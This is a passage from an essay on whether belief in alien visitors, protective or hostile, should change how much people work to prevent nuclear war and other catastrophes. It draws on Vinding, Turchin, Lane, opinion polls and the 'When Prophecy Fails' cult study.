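
(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.015) ≈ 17%

Vinding thinks the evidence looks more like the second case. He points to the 2004 Nimitz incident, in which US Navy pilots reported a fast-moving, Tic Tac-shaped object. The estimate depends almost entirely on how a reader judges this evidence, and one who thinks the pilots misjudged something ordinary stays close to 0.1%. Vinding treats all these numbers as rough and argues that even 0.1% is high enough to matter.

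If aliens are here, Vinding reasons, they are probably far more powerful than humans and want to stay that way. People's main influence on the distant future might then be through what the aliens learn from them. If humans prepare to fight, the aliens may come to expect conflict with other civilisations too, and if humans cooperate, they may expect cooperation. People would still have some influence, so this isn't fatalism, but that influence would be very hard to use. Vinding is unsure which of the two lessons would be better to teach.

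He also considers aliens who would decide the long-term future in the same way whatever humans did, and suggests that people should then put more effort into helping others in the short term. That could still include work on existential risk, because a nuclear war would kill people who are alive now. In the earlier example, Ruth's year of campaigning was worth 80 lives counting only the present population, so the aliens' control of the distant future would not change that estimate. It would matter a great deal, though, to someone who campaigns mainly for future generations.

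### Whether someone would step in

Aliens might also protect humanity from itself. Vinding suggests that if they came to study life on Earth, they would have a reason to prevent human self-destruction, since they could learn more from a civilisation that survived. We can add this to the earlier model. If *v* is the chance that visitors are here and *r* is the chance that they would stop the catastrophe, Ruth's year is worth

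80 × (1 − *v* × *r*)

lives before costs. If *v* is 0.1%, even a certain rescue lowers the value only from 80 lives to 79.9. If *v* is 17%, a certain rescue lowers it to about 66. Someone who is sure that visitors are here and 90% sure that they would step in gets 8 lives, which is still more than the two that the malaria charity would save. Protection therefore weakens the case for reducing other risks, but on these invented numbers it defeats the case only for someone who is more than 97.5% confident of rescue.

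Indifferent visitors would leave the value at 80. Hostile visitors who were going to kill everyone soon anyway would weaken the case as much as protective ones, because the people Ruth saved from a nuclear war would die in the attack. An attack a hundred years later would weaken it less, because nearly everyone she saved would already have lived a full life.

Extraterrestrials could affect the argument even if they are very far away. *What Is At Stake?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, says there is some comfort in the thought that not all of the future's value depends on what humans do now. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* argues more cautiously that there is some reason to put improving the future ahead of preventing extinction from causes other than AI if other civilisations would make good use of the space humans left empty, but that preventing extinction matters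 more if they would use it badly. Neither argument would console someone who mainly wants her children to live.

### Dangers with and without aliens

In *UAP and Global Catastrophic Risks*, Alexey Turchin of the Science for Life Extension Foundation lists ways UFOs could contribute to a global catastrophe. He assumes that the Nimitz incident really happened and sorts the possible explanations for UFOs into three levels. The first consists of lies, hoaxes and mistakes. The second includes secret weapons and ball lightning, which would be surprising but consistent with what we know about the world. The third includes alien spacecraft and other ideas that would overturn that knowledge. Turchin thinks the higher levels are less probable but would have worse consequences, and he concludes that UFOs increase the overall risk of catastrophe.

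Some of the dangers Turchin describes don't require aliens. An unidentified object might be mistaken for a missile attack and start a nuclear war. He repeats a story about an American base in Greenland that reported a Soviet attack and then lost contact, though he accepts that the cause may have been mundane, such as meteors. If this sort of mistake is possible, UFO sightings strengthen the case for preventing accidental war, whatever the objects are. He also warns that if there is nothing behind the sightings, studying them may divert money and attention from real dangers, including AI and global warming.

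Other dangers do depend on the visitors' attitude. Turchin suggests they might leave humans alone until human technology passes some unknown threshold, and then destroy humanity without warning. He therefore advises against provoking them, especially with lasers, because a spacecraft might dodge a missile but could not dodge a laser beam. This is a reason for restraint with one kind of weapon, but it is little help with other risks, because nobody knows where the threshold is.

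He thinks the visitors, if they exist, are mostly indifferent to people. Only a few reports describe UFOs harming anyone, but he infers from them that the visitors do not value human life for its own sake. If so, they could stop holding back if their circumstances changed. Eighty years without an attack would then be poor evidence that humanity has a protector, and people would have as much reason as ever to prevent their own catastrophes.

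Turchin is more hopeful about rescue, but less convincing. He suggests that an unknown intelligence might be more likely to save humanity than humanity is to save itself, even if that intelligence probably doesn't exist. This is possible only if humanity's own prospects are terrible. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the century unaided, the most pessimistic expert estimate he mentions, and there is a 1% chance that protectors exist. Even if they were certain to help, humanity's chance of survival would rise only to 50.5%. Turchin also thinks visitors are unlikely to prevent a disaster, because that would interfere with the natural course of human life that they presumably came to watch.

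Protection by a non-human intelligence could also have drawbacks. Turchin writes that if an alien power had stopped the First World War, there would have been no Hiroshima and no Moon landing, but people would live like domestic animals. He counts a lasting restriction on human potential, such as a ban on going into space, as a possible catastrophe. A person who wants humanity to govern itself may therefore have reason to prevent a nuclear war before a non-human intelligence has to intervene.

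### A civilisation that removes its rivals

The most threatening of these arguments appears in a philosophy journal paper, Lane's (2025) *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*. Lane argues that scholars should treat the presence of aliens as a rational hypothesis, but he does not claim that it is true. He reasons that any advanced civilisation would probably seek survival and resources, because it would need both to achieve anything else. To survive, it would want to find possible rivals before they became dangerous. It would also want information, including about other planets' life, technology and art.

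Lane thinks such a civilisation could pursue both goals with probes that build copies of themselves from local materials. At 1% of the speed of light, they could spread from the centre of the galaxy to its edge in about five million years. They would study each inhabited planet in secret and end its civilisation, perhaps without killing everyone, once the danger it posed outweighed the value of what they could still learn from it.

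On this account, humans are still here because they aren't dangerous yet. Lane expects a civilisation to seem much more dangerous once it has artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at any intellectual task), because such AI would speed up the development of every other technology. If he is right, the presence of hostile visitors would strengthen the case for slowing AI down, since people would have reason to fear both the AI itself and the visitors' reaction to it.

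The effect on nuclear risk is harder to work out. The visitors might prevent a nuclear war, because they would lose a source of information if humans destroyed themselves. But they might also let it happen, since it would rid them of a possible rival with no effort on their part. They would have less reason to intervene as human technology became more dangerous, so someone who accepts Lane's argument shouldn't rely on being rescued, especially in the century when the danger is greatest.

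His visitors would also leave people some control, because what humans build would affect whether the visitors attack. But to stay safe in the long run, humanity would have to stay weak for ever or become strong without a far more advanced observer noticing. A believer would have good reason to support a pause in AI development, and little reason to think the pause could ever safely end.

Vinding doubts that removing a threat could be the visitors' main motive, since they could have done so long ago. Lane answers that they are still learning. Both are reasoning about what any intelligent agent would want, and humans are the only example they can check this against. Lane also assumes that a whole civilisation would act as one agent towards outsiders, which humans have never done.

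### How people expect to react

Psychologists have studied how people react to the idea of extraterrestrial life, but not to the idea of extraterrestrial rule. *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues, 2018), a study by psychologists at Arizona State University, used software that counts emotional words. After a pilot study of news reports, the researchers asked 501 people to write about how they and the rest of humanity would react to news of microbes from beyond Earth. Another 256 people read and responded to a real newspaper story about either possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite or the creation of synthetic life.

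People wrote about extraterrestrial microbes in more positive than negative terms, and more about rewards than risks. They also responded more positively to the Martian fossils than to synthetic life. They expected to take the news better than humanity in general would. But microbes can't govern people, so these results are very weak evidence of how people would respond to losing control.

In July 2026, the polling firm Big Data Poll asked 3,005 American adults what would happen to society if the public were told that intelligent life exists and has been visiting Earth. Coast to Coast AM, a radio programme about UFOs and other unexplained phenomena, reports in *New Survey Explores Americans' Opinions on UFO Disclosure* (2026) that about 55% expected a change for the better, 27% no major change and 18% a change for the worse.

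YouGov had found almost the opposite in November 2025, when 29% thought an alien visit would have a negative effect on human civilisation and only 14% thought it would have a positive one. The wording may explain much of the difference. Big Data Poll described visits that had already happened, apparently without disaster, while YouGov asked about a visit that might still go badly. In YouGov's survey, people who thought aliens had already visited were about half as likely to expect a negative effect as those who thought they hadn't (22% against 43%). Believing that aliens have been here for years may be reassuring, or people who like the idea of alien visits may be quicker to believe in them.

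People also seem to trust themselves more than others. In another July survey, of 2,000 Americans by Talker Research, 55% thought society was not prepared to comprehend the existence of otherworldly beings, Columbia Gorge News reports. The uNHIdden Foundation produced a framework in 2026 for preparing for such news, but the framework isn't evidence of how people would react.

All of this concerns how people *think* they would react. Real announcements have so far had little visible effect. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported on the Pentagon's UFO research and published a video from the Nimitz incident, and Turchin observes that no social upheaval followed. He writes that people didn't know what to do with the information, so they carried on with their lives. The files released in 2026 seem to have had a similar reception. In both cases, though, the public saw only unexplained sightings,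 and nobody offered proof of visitors or said that visitors were in charge.

### Waiting for a flying saucer

A few small groups have organised their lives around a belief in alien visitors. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter sent observers to join the group in secret. In their account, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), some members left their jobs or gave away possessions, and on the last night they removed the metal from their clothes to board the saucer safely.

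Members of Martin's group did not try to stop the flood, which they thought was beyond human control, but they worked hard to be ready for the rescue. They resembled Fiske's survivalists in this respect. When no flood came, Martin received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster. Members who accepted it could believe afterwards that they had saved the world.

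Festinger and his colleagues reported that the group, which had mostly avoided publicity, then began trying to win converts. They explained the change as a way to reduce the discomfort, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance, of holding a belief that had plainly failed. The book became a classic, and people still cite it as proof that failed prophecies make believers more committed.

Thomas Kelly disputed this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), after reading Festinger's newly unsealed papers. Kelly argues that the group had sought converts well before the prophecy failed, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the members soon gave up their beliefs. According to Kelly, the researchers also interfered by fabricating psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted to triggering the main events. If Kelly is right, the case is not evidence that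 belief in rescue survives disappointment. It is also weaker evidence about how the members behaved before December, since the observers may have encouraged them.

Other groups have responded to similar beliefs very differently. Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves in California in March 1997 because they expected to leave Earth on a spacecraft they thought was following a comet. The Raëlians, who believe that extraterrestrials created life on Earth, have spent decades trying to build an embassy to welcome them back. Believers' actions seem to depend on what they think the visitors want from them. We can't infer much from such small, unusual groups about the millions of people who believe in visitors but live ordinary lives.

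### Trusting God and trusting visitors

The closest survey evidence comes from the End of World Beliefs study, in which people who believed more strongly in a divine cause gave less support to extreme action against global risks. This suggests that people who think benevolent visitors are in charge would also support less action. Compensatory control theory also supports this inference.

But this is an inference from one belief to another, and the two differ in ways that could matter. Most religious believers think God is good, and their religion teaches them what God expects. Visitors might be indifferent or hostile, and Turchin finds their reported behaviour so absurd that nobody could predict it. This unpredictability, like that of an inscrutable machine, might make believing in visitors more discouraging than believing in God. Someone who thinks hostile visitors are in charge has more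 in common with Omar than with someone who trusts in providence.

No published study appears to have measured how believing that a non-human intelligence controls humanity's future affects people's willingness to act against catastrophe. Gallup could start by asking people who believe in alien visitors whether those visitors control events on Earth and whether they would let humanity destroy itself. It could then ask all respondents whether they would give money or time to prevent a nuclear war. Without the question about self-destruction, believers who expect rescue would be grouped with those who expect none, and averaging their answers would obscure any difference in their willingness to act.
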